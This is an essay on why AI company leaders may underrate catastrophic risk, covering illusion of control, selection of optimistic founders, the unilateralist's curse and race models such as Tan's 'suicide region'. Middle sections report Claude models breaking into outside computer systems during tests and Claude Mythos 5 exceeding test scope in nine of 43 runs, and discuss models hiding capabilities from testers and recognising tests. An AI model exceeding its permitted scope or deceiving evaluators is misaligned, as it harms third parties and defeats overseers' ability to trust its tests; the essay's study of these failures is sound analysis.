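Anaesthetists seem to have made the second mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares quote a history of the field by Hyman and Silver in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By the 1950s, anaesthesia killed between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients, and the rate stayed much the same for over two decades. Doctors probably regarded each death as an unpreventable tragedy. The death rate later fell about a hundredfold, after they adopted a simple set of monitoring standards.

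AI leaders could underestimate their influence over other people and also overestimate how well anyone can control AI. Musk has said that AI would arrive with or without him, which implies he has almost no influence over what other people do. But anyone who builds superintelligence and expects to survive is assuming that they or someone else will have a good deal of control over it. People have at least some experience making agreements with rivals, but nobody has ever controlled a superintelligence.

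### Traders, students and powerful people

In 2003 Mark Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues tested 107 traders at four investment banks in London. Each trader watched an index move on a screen and pressed keys that the researchers said might affect it, though the keys had no effect. The traders who believed most strongly that they had raised the index earned less than the others, and their managers rated their performance lower. This is only a correlation, but it is some evidence against the idea that such illusions help people get ahead, as studies of overconfident chief executives might suggest.

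In a 2000 study, Mark Simon, Susan Houghton and Karl Aquino asked 191 business students whether they would start a venture described in a written case. Students who felt more in control saw less risk in the venture, and those who saw less risk were more willing to start it. Overconfidence in their answers to factual questions (overprecision) didn't lower the risk they saw, so a feeling of control may matter more for this decision. But a written case has no true level of control to compare with that feeling, so the study can't show which students overrated their control.

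In a 2009 study, Nathanael Fast and colleagues asked some participants to write about a time when they had held power over somebody, then gave all participants a chance to win money on the roll of a die. Everyone who had written about holding power chose to roll the die themselves, compared with under 70% of the others. Other experiments in the series found that power made people feel in control of outcomes they couldn't influence. If this is right, running a large AI company could itself make a leader more confident about alignment. The evidence is weak, though, because psychologists who repeat short writing exercises of this kind with larger samples have often found no effect.

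The failed retests of Langer's lottery experiment show that a striking result from one small study is weak evidence until somebody repeats it. They aren't direct evidence against any of these three studies, which used different methods.

### A gamble or a task?

James March and Zur Shapira's 1987 article on how managers think about risk is the closest to technology leaders, because it draws on interviews and surveys of senior executives. The executives distinguished taking risks from gambling because they thought skill and information could improve the odds in business, whereas a gambler can't change the odds. About three-quarters of the executives in one set of interviews saw risk as controllable. Managers facing a risky choice tended to look for ways to change it, such as gathering more information or negotiating, instead of accepting or rejecting it as it stood.

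Amodei makes almost the same distinction when he objects to picturing AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". His objection is reasonable for an executive, and usually healthy, because a manager who hears that a product has a 40% chance of failing should ask how to lower that chance.

Like a founder's persistence, the habit is more dangerous when there is no recovering from the first failure. March and Shapira also observed that society admires risk-taking and condemns gambling, but often uses the outcome to decide which one it was. An executive whose risks have turned out well has therefore heard for years that they came from good judgement, and some of them probably did.

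### The inside view

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described a related error in 1993. People who take the inside view forecast a project from its own details, such as the plan, the team and the obstacles they can foresee, instead of taking the outside view and asking how similar projects fared. The inside view leaves out the many obstacles that nobody has thought of yet, even though it feels better informed.

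One example comes from Kahneman's own experience on a team writing a school curriculum. The members privately estimated how long it would take, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a member who knew the field how other such teams had done. The member said about 40% had given up, and he couldn't think of any that had finished in under seven years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. He had known all this when he made his own estimate but hadn't used it. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

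The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. It persists even when people are asked for a pessimistic forecast. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross reported that students took an average of 56 days to finish their theses, after predicting an average of 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it could.

AI companies have made forecasts of this kind. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The company said it was optimistic, though success wasn't guaranteed. OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later, after both of its leaders had resigned. The four years run until July 2027, so the forecast hasn't failed yet. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the team's former head put his P(doom) at more than 10% and less than 90%, which suggests he didn't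 think the danger was under control.

More recent statements are vaguer. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, writing as So8res (2026), describes a September 2026 interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Amodei had put that chance at 25% a year earlier, so he may have lowered his estimate, or he may not consider 25% all that high.

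Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI executives to a contractor who has never built a bridge, dismisses engineers' letters about the retaining walls, and promises at most a 20% chance of any trouble. A veteran could support such an estimate with a record of past bridges. They think the beginner's 20% is what people say when they can't deny a risk but don't want to worry anyone. The comparison is a fair criticism of the basis for the estimate, but it doesn't show that the right number is higher, since a beginner could also be too pessimistic.

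### What could superintelligence be compared with?

Taking the outside view means judging by similar cases, and the choice of cases largely decides the answer. Ambitious research projects usually run late. First attempts at difficult machines, such as rockets, often fail, and engineers learn from the failures. Both comparisons suggest that anyone trying to align a superintelligence is unlikely to succeed on schedule and at the first try. But every prediction that the world would end by a date now past has been wrong. A forecaster who starts from those predictions will put the risk very low, as the sceptics did in the long debate between forecasters.

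Both comparisons are flawed. An alignment project that finishes late does no harm if superintelligence arrives equally late, so the gap between the two is what matters. Doomsday predictions were bound to have a perfect record of failure, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one.

AI's own record is reassuring but short. If 30 powerful models had each carried almost a 10% risk of catastrophe, there would still have been a 5% chance of releasing them all without one. A record of 30 releases without a catastrophe would therefore make risks much above 10% per release unlikely, but it would provide little evidence about smaller risks. This estimate applies to the next model only if that model resembles the earlier ones.

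Smaller claims are more useful to examine because they have precedents. Nobody has ever aligned a superintelligence, but AI companies have often said that a test environment was sealed or that their monitoring would catch a problem, and outsiders can compare those claims with what happened.

### How much control do developers have?

Developers do have some control over the danger. They decide how to train a model, what to test, who gets access first and when to hold it back. A staged release, which gives a model to a few users before everyone else, lets a company find faults while they still do little harm. So leaders overrate their control only when they are more confident in it than the evidence justifies.

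Amodei defended Anthropic's record along these lines in October 2026, in a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He calls the company's strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that AI can be built responsibly. His examples include strong safeguards against biological misuse, and he says the company has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. These measures give Anthropic real control over the danger of people misusing an AI that otherwise does what its makers intend, but they are much weaker evidence that it could control an AI that works against its makers.

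Mowshowitz frames the disagreement as one about what AI safety requires. If it mainly needs competent operations and people who care, Anthropic looks capable of it, once it has fixed some incompetent operations. If the problems go far beyond that, things look grim for everyone, however careful the company is.

Häggström thinks a macho "we can handle it" culture partly drives the companies, though he quotes no executive to show it. He makes a stronger case against their safety tests. No finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter. A model that could deceive its testers might hide what it can do, so testers can trust the results only if they already know that it can't or won't deceive them. Staff also have to run a model inside the company to test it, which is risky if the model is good at manipulating people. In the terms used above, c may be high for today's models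 and fall as they become more capable.

Some recent failures were much more ordinary. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting material for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

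For months, people at a company known for its caution thought a barrier was in place when it wasn't. But they also corrected the mistake, published it and investigated much more thoroughly the second time, which suggests they wanted to know how much control they had. One of Calvin's criticisms concerns a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that such incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. That explanation is comforting because a wrong setting is easy to fix, but the company later backed away from it.

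It wasn't the whole explanation. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately switched on internet access, as they normally did then. Claude Mythos 5 still went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had turned off the cyber safeguards that protect the public versions, so the rate of about one run in five doesn't apply to ordinary use.

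### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, has compared several of Anthropic's claims about risk with the evidence behind them. The most relevant comparison is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026). Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

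So the low risk came mostly from a small r, and the size of c is still unknown. An illusion of control could easily grow in this situation. Year after year the company takes precautions and no catastrophe follows, so it would be natural to credit the precautions. If the models' limited capability was what prevented a catastrophe, that protection will disappear as they improve, and the company will have to rely on safeguards that nobody has seen prevent one.

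Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes fairly modest claims about the company's control over the danger. It calls it "very unlikely" that the company has failed to notice severe, pervasive misalignment, but says that if such misalignment did exist, the company would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent the catastrophic harm. It also lists ways in which it could be wrong, for example that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

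Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing. Some examples Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had found a similar gap between conclusion and evidence in Anthropic's February report, which rated the risk from AI automating research and development as very low. METR (2026) agreed with the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It objected to a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

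By the August report, Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from very low to low, so its confidence had fallen as the models improved, as one would expect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees with the rating, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, which is useful only if the company notices the crossing in time to act.

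Outsiders can't fully judge these disputes. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a sensible precaution in a race, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement of how much control Anthropic has.

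## Who ends up running an AI company?

Optimists can end up leading a field even if nobody in it has a bias such as overconfidence or the illusion of control, because the people who see the most danger don't start companies.

### Ten careful founders

Suppose ten people could each found an AI company, and each would do so only if they thought the risk of catastrophe was below 10%. The true risk is 20%. Each person estimates it honestly, and their errors are independent of one another. The errors average zero and follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between 12% and 28%.

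Each person has about an 11% chance of estimating the risk below 10%, so any one of them will probably stay out. But there is about a 67% chance that at least one of the ten goes ahead. The lowest of the ten estimates averages about 8%, less than half the true risk.

| Potential founders | Chance that at least one acts | Average of the lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 20% |
| 3 | 28% | 13% |
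| 10 | 67% | 8% |
| 30 | 96% | 4% |

Each founder started out as likely as anyone else to overestimate the danger. But someone who interviewed only the founders would find that all of them had badly underestimated it, and might wrongly conclude that founders are reckless.

Assuming that people's errors are independent is a strong assumption, since people who might start AI companies read the same papers and talk to one another. If half of the variance in their errors were shared, the chance that at least one person acts would fall from 67% to about 42%. If they all made the same error, the chance would be 11%, the same as for one person. The bell curve is also an approximation that allows a few impossible estimates below zero. Real estimates of AI risk vary by much more than 8 points, which would make the lowest estimate even more misleading.

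### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave this problem its name. In their model, N people each want to act only if the action would be good for everyone. If p is the chance that any one of them mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the chance that somebody takes it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, for example, but it took only one who thought a few could do little harm. Thomas Austin, a landowner, introduced them in 1859, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

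One remedy is for everyone to share their evidence before anyone acts. If the ten founders averaged their estimates, the average would fall below 10% only about once in 26,000 times. Averaging would be much less effective if the founders shared some of the same errors. If half the variance were shared, the average would still fall below 10% about 5% of the time.

People can allow for the curse even when they can't talk to each other. A sensible bidder in an auction offers less than their own estimate of what the item is worth, because winning suggests that the estimate was too high. Similarly, a founder should ask what it would mean if everybody else had considered the same question and declined. Each of the ten would have to act only if their estimate was below about 1.7% to bring the group's chance of acting back down to 11%.

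Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people keep their own opinions but let the group decide, for instance by majority vote. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would work fairly well, because tall people are no more optimistic than anyone else. They point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who gave up the chance to act because they thought it was a bad idea. A vote among the heads of AI companies would have this flaw, since in the example it would include whoever had founded a company but nobody who had declined to.

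The main objection is that mavericks are responsible for much of human progress. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle may not have done more good than harm in the past. But they reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up their concession.

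Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions usually contain the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because years of trials will catch most dangers. Society also benefits when entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people consider worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for tail risks, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and says future AI is all three. This seems the right test, because an optimist who builds a misaligned superintelligence may not be able to undo the mistake, as they could by closing a bad restaurant.

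### Can choosing a plan make someone too confident?

A similar effect can occur when one person chooses among several plans. Van den Steen (2004) shows in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* that someone who picks the plan that seems most likely to succeed will tend to pick one whose chances they have overestimated.

Suppose a founder considers five ways to align a superintelligence, each with a true 50% chance of working, and the founder's estimates of those chances are unbiased with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best-looking plan will seem to have about a 62% chance, so the founder will be about 12 points too confident in it. The founder could correct for this by lowering the estimate for that plan, and lowering it more if there were many plans or the evidence was weak.

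According to Van den Steen, the same process makes people expect to do better than others and overestimate their control over the outcome. They also tend to credit their successes to their own choices and blame their failures on outside causes. So some of the evidence that founders are overconfident may reflect how they chose their projects rather than vanity.

### Which founders do investors choose?

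Someone who thinks the risk is low still needs a great deal of money to build a frontier AI company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) attributes founders' appetite for risk partly to venture capital, which relies on a few enormous successes to pay for many failures.

Suppose an investor can back either cautious founders, who reliably triple the money, or bold ones, who have a 5% chance of multiplying it by 100 and otherwise lose it all. The bold founders return five times the money on average. With 50 of them, the investor has a 92% chance of at least one big success, although each founder has a 95% chance of failing. The investor will therefore prefer people who are willing to accept those odds or who don't realise how bad they are.

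Spreading money across 50 companies works because the others can survive when one fails. If one company caused human extinction, the investor and the other 49 companies would be gone too. Venture capitalists share this downside, but being used to backing companies that will probably fail doesn't prepare them for it. Insurers, by contrast, lose money when they misjudge disasters, which is why *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes giving them a role in managing catastrophic risks from AI.

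This is a plausible account of investors' incentives, but it doesn't show that investors chose today's AI leaders for their boldness. To find out, someone would have to compare the founders investors backed with those they turned down.

### Promotion and survival

Companies may also promote people who underestimate risk. *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection* describes a 2008 model by Goel and Thakor in which managers compete to replace a retiring chief executive. Overconfident managers underestimate the risk of their projects, so they take more risk and are more likely to produce the best result.

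For example, ten equally able managers compete for the top job, which goes to whoever earns the most this year. Eight choose a project that reliably earns 10. The other two each choose a project that they think has a 50% chance of earning 30 and otherwise earns nothing. The true chance is 25%, so these projects earn only 7.5 on average and are the worse choice. But there is a 44% chance that at least one of the two managers earns 30 and beats all eight cautious ones.

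*Manager Attribute and CEO Selection* finds that overconfident chief executives are disproportionately common in innovative industries, which fits the model. The same pattern could also arise if innovative companies attracted confident people, or if success at those companies made people confident.

Some companies may even want an overconfident manager. *Confidence and Organizations* (Espitia, 2026) models managers who overestimate how accurate their own information is. In the model, a company benefits from such a manager if a well-calibrated one would respond too weakly to new information, for instance because they dislike change. The overconfident manager wouldn't necessarily be complacent about AI, because they would also overreact to an alarming test result.

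Altman, Amodei and Musk did not rise by promotion to run the companies they helped to found, so competition between companies is probably more relevant to them than competition for promotion. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 1991 model by March in which winning under intense competition depends more on excessive risk-taking than on merit. If many AI companies take different gambles, some will survive by luck, and their leaders may come to trust the judgement that led them to gamble.

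### Is a big success a sign of good judgement?

*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that correctly predicting a huge success can be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a hunch predict them often and are sometimes right.

Suppose 5 of 100 new companies will become giants. A careful judge picks 4 companies and gets 2 right, while a wild judge picks 50 and gets 4 right. The wild judge finds twice as many giants but makes 47 mistakes (46 wrong picks and one missed giant), compared with the careful judge's 5.

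The researchers tested the idea with laboratory experiments and with forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the Wall Street Journal. One forecaster correctly predicted six unusual events, more than anyone else, but had the worst overall record. *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that this person's forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other experts. Another forecaster correctly predicted high inflation after learning that a jeans maker couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

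Denrell extends the argument to entrepreneurs, whose results depend much more on luck than a sprinter's do. He adds that a lucky year gives a firm an advantage in the next one. But he tested economic forecasters and people in a laboratory, and running a company requires more than making predictions, partly because a founder can help make a prediction come true.

OpenAI's founders bet on superintelligence in 2015, when most people thought it was science fiction. The bet paid off spectacularly, but it is weak evidence that they judge danger well. (The same caution applies to critics such as Yudkowsky, who also took superintelligence seriously long before most people did.)

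People inside the companies would probably reply that they have been right more than once. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that staff remember the arguments people made two and four years ago, which "just turned out to be false." That record deserves some weight, but many of the correct calls depended on the same bet, that AI would keep improving, so they count for less than the same number of unrelated successes. They also concern what AI can do, and even a decade of being right about that doesn't show that someone is right about whether anyone can control it.

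### Are most founders overconfident, then?

In an example from Chwolka and Raith, a fifth of the population is overconfident. Overconfidence nearly doubles a person's chance of entering a market, yet only 32% of the entrants are overconfident.

However, the leader of a successful AI company has passed through more than one such filter. If getting funded favours overconfident people as strongly as entering does, their share rises from 32% to 47%, and if surviving the competition favours them equally, it rises to 62%. Three moderate filters can therefore turn an overconfident minority into a majority. Nobody has measured these filters for AI companies, and some may work against overconfident people, since a reckless founder can run out of money or scare off good staff.

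### Do founders like risk, or misjudge it?

People might start dangerous projects because they think the risk is small, or because they are willing to accept a large risk. In the first example, everyone had the same limit on the risk they would accept, but their estimates of the risk varied. Suppose instead that all ten founders correctly put the risk at 20%, but their limits vary, with an average of 10% and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The chance that at least one goes ahead is again 67%.

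So founding an AI company doesn't show whether the founder misjudged the risk or knowingly accepted it. The difference matters because more evidence would stop only a founder who had misjudged the risk. A majority vote or a law could stop either.

Experiments only partly support the common belief, repeated in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, that founders enjoy risk. *Entrepreneurs Under Uncertainty* (Holm, Opper and Nee, 2013) compared 700 chief executives from the Yangzi delta in China with 200 other people. The executives were more willing to compete and to trust others, but no more willing to take a gamble, whether the odds were known or unknown.

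*Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2016) compared entrepreneurs in a Western country with managers and employees. The entrepreneurs described themselves as less averse to risk than the other groups. When real money was at stake, they differed from those groups in minding losses less.

Under the decision rule, a weaker dislike of losses could substantially raise the risk a founder would accept. Suppose that death counts as a loss of 9 units for an ordinary person only because they weigh losses twice as heavily as gains. A founder who weighed them equally would put the loss at 4.5, and the highest risk they would accept would rise from 10% to 18%. But these experiments involved modest sums of money, and someone who isn't bothered by losing a bet may still be terrified of dying.

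Entrepreneurs' earnings also suggest that something other than a realistic estimate of profit attracts many of them. Many new businesses close within five years, most of them probably at a loss, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Why Entrepreneurs Fail*. Chwolka and Raith cite a 2000 study by Hamilton, which found that entrepreneurs earn less than employees, and a 2010 study by Hall and Woodward, which estimated that founding a company backed by venture capital leaves people worse off on average once their dislike of risk is counted. Founders might accept these prospects because they overestimate their chances, don't mind risk, or enjoy running their own company enough to accept less money.

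Together with the earlier surveys of founders' beliefs, these findings suggest that misjudgement matters more than a general love of risk. AI leaders may be exceptions. Amodei's estimate is 25%, so a low estimate of the risk doesn't explain why he proceeds. A willingness to compete and bear losses might be part of the reason.

### What happens when worried staff leave?

Selection continues after a company has started, because worried people can leave. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the leaders of OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team, resigned in May 2024, as Tan notes. Well-known departures have followed different paths:

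| Who left | Company | What they did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and Anthropic's other founders | OpenAI | Started a rival company |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI | Started Safe Superintelligence Inc. |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google | Warned the public |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Refused to sign away his right to criticise the company |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | Publicly accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives |

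Some of these worried people stopped working for AI developers, but others left to start new AI companies, so they stayed in the race and added competitors to it.

Departures can lower the average concern inside a company even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose half the staff put the risk at 30% and half put it at 10%, so the average is 20%. Each year, 20% of the more worried group and 10% of the other group leave. After four years, if nobody new has joined, the more worried group makes up 38% of the remaining staff and the average estimate is just under 18%. The change is modest, but it could matter more if the people who leave are the ones most willing to argue with the leader.

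It is hard to tell how much of this has happened. The public hears mainly from people who leave with a warning, and much less from those who leave for money or boredom. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after two to four years. But the founders of Thinking Machines Lab, another start-up, also left OpenAI after three to four years on average, so leaving after a few years is not in itself a sign of alarm. Still, *Pathways to AGI* concludes that this turnover concentrates safety research outside the largest company.

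AI companies also seem to attract recruits who expect AI to become extremely powerful, which is a reason for fear as well as hope. Frontier-company staff interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* said that "deep believers" often join from academia. All the interviewees from frontier companies had thought seriously about AI that improves itself, and one said that the leaders openly raise their worries about it. A PhD student, by contrast, doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all.

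### Why did worried people found AI companies?

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the people who genuinely understood the threat didn't start AI companies, and that the people who started them had found some way to convince themselves it would be fine. The two say they know this because they spoke to many of the founders beforehand.

Yet several founders were unusually worried about AI. Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence before he co-founded OpenAI, and Musk warned that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons before he started xAI. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, has said that if developers don't program the first human-level systems correctly, natural selection will favour systems that put their own survival first. If ordinary optimism decided who founded AI companies, few founders would be this worried.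 Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that founding a company shows that a person hadn't really understood the danger, but then no founder could be evidence against their claim.

Selection may instead favour people who are worried about AI and also believe in themselves. Tan uses the term "benevolent preemption" for the motive of a developer that hurries to beat rivals it thinks are less safe. Tan links this motive to the unilateralist's curse, although Bostrom and colleagues define the curse for actions that are equally good or bad whoever takes them. Here the founders would be wrong about their own advantage over a rival.

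As the earlier example of a careful founder showed, someone with an even chance of winning may need to be at least 6 points safer than the rival to offset the risk that racing adds. Suppose ten people who are all just as safe as the rival consider entering. Each makes an unbiased estimate of their own advantage, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Each has only about a 7% chance of thinking they are at least 6 points safer, but there is a 50% chance that at least one of them does. Anyone who does will enter and make the world more dangerous, even if they have judged the rival's risk perfectly.

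In this case, someone who thinks the rival carries only a 5% risk has no safety reason to start a company, because they can't be 6 points safer. Only people who are quite frightened of AI in somebody else's hands have such a reason, and those who overrate their own carefulness are the most likely to act on it. So a founder's early warnings can be sincere, and even accurate, without being evidence that the founder is the right person to build the technology.

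## Can a race make it rational to risk everyone's life?

People who start an AI company because they distrust their rivals are already reasoning as competitors in a race. This reasoning requires only certain assumptions about what rivals will do, so people can follow it without being overconfident or drawn to risk.

### Two claims about rivals

The race argument rests on either of two claims. The first is that stopping changes nothing, because someone else will build the technology. Musk made this argument in July 2023, when he said that AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, seemed bound to happen and that he could "either be a spectator or a participant", according to Fortune (2023). The second is that a rival's victory would be worse. Musk also said he didn't want one company to dominate AI. In February 2023, Altman wrote that a misaligned superintelligence could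 do grievous harm, and that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could too.

The claim that someone else will build the same thing at the same risk fits poorly with the claim that a rival's victory would be worse. The first implies that it hardly matters who builds it, so a leader has an excuse for taking part but no duty to. The second implies that who wins matters a great deal and that taking part changes the outcome.

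*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But few of those programmes could pay for the computers that frontier models now need, so far fewer rivals could soon replace a company that stopped.

### How a race wears away safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between n teams that would all prefer a safe AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to its rivals, where e is the level of enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at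 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes slightly more likely to win. The extra danger matters to it only if it does win, which happens one time in n. The benefit and the cost balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. So more teams and more enmity both lead to less safety. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

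| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0% | 34% | 1% |

The risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. Extra teams usually add to the danger, but they can reduce it when capability counts for much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With μ, the relative importance of capability, at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

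For a leader who fears death far more than defeat, enmity is close to zero. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and extinction −100, enmity is about 0.01. Two such teams take almost no risk if everyone knows every team's capability, but they still take a lot of risk if each knows only its own capability, because their scores are then so close that a small cut in safety can win the race. Apart from that case, a very dangerous race between two teams requires leaders who mind losing nearly as much as dying.

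### Tan's suicide region

Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion with a preemption game, in which each player can wait but loses the prize if the other moves first. The two players are countries, such as the United States and China, though Tan expects the main result to hold for more players and for companies. Let p be the risk of catastrophe, V the prize, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player, and I the cost of launching. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

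going first = (1 − p) × V − p × D − I

going second = −p × D

The expected loss from catastrophe, p × D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares them. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

For example, suppose the prize is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −100 and the risk of catastrophe is 20%, ignoring the cost of launching. If the rival will deploy anyway, going first is worth 0.8 − 20 = −19.2 and going second is worth −20, so going first is better by 0.8. If a catastrophe were worth −1,000, the payoffs would be −199.2 and −200, and the gap would still be 0.8. Yet both players would be far better off if neither deployed, because each would then get 0.

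Under nuclear deterrence, a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as its enemy doesn't strike either, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason both sides have to wait. In Tan's game, however, the player who waits suffers the same catastrophe as the player who deploys.

Now suppose launching lowers a player's payoff by 0.4. A player who expects the rival to deploy will want to go first if the prize is above 0.5. But the prize must be above 25.5 for deploying to be better than nobody deploying. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The region widens if the loss from catastrophe rises to 1,000, because the upper limit goes up to 250.5 while the lower one stays at 0.5.

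A worse catastrophe leaves players' eagerness to deploy unchanged, though it makes the expected outcome of deploying worse. But it does make players keener if they think they are safer than their rivals. Going first then has an additional value, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It equals the loss from a catastrophe, D, multiplied by the difference in risk. If D is 100 and a player expects to be 1 percentage point safer than the rival, the premium is 1, which is more than the 0.8 from the prize. The premium grows with D, so the players who most fear a catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry.

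### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan suggests two ways to close the suicide region. The first is a penalty that falls only on the player who deploys, so it doesn't cancel out. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, so developers would deposit money beforehand and lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. In the two-player game, the liability has to be twice the cost of catastrophe to make the player who deploys account for both players' losses. Tan admits that no company or country could deposit that much, but thinks smaller deposits would still help.

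The sum needed may be smaller than Tan suggests. In the example, twice the cost of catastrophe is 200. Under Tan's equation, a developer loses this only when the AI turns out to be misaligned, 20% of the time, but it would lose the proposed deposit for certain. A deposit of 40 would have the same effect. If the prize is only 1, anything above 0.8 would be enough, since a player gains only 0.8 by going first. A more serious difficulty is that somebody must have the power to collect deposits from both rivals, because if only one faces the penalty, the other will still deploy.

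The second remedy is to share the prize. If the player who goes second gets a share S, the advantage of going first shrinks to 0.8 × (1 − 2S), which is zero when they split the prize equally. AI companies could do this through a windfall clause, a promise to give away a large part of any enormous profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If two teams with an enmity of 1 promise half the winnings to causes that both value as highly as their own profits, their enmity falls to 0.5. When the teams know each other's capabilities, this lowers the risk of disaster from 67% to 42% and raises each team's expected payoff from 0.17 to 0.44.

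Selfish teams would therefore want to sign a windfall clause, as long as everyone else did. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once all competitors have joined. They also warn that a winner might become powerful enough to ignore it. The clause would do little to discourage leaders from racing for military power or a place in history, which are harder to share than profits.

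### When shared ruin doesn't cancel

In Tan's game, the rival will deploy at the same risk whatever the leader does, so the loss from a catastrophe cancels out of the leader's decision. The table adds the possibility that the rival would hold back if the leader did.

| | Rival will deploy if the leader doesn't | Rival will hold back if the leader does |
|---|---|---|
| Leader deploys | −19.2 | −19.2 |
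| Leader abstains | −20 | 0 |

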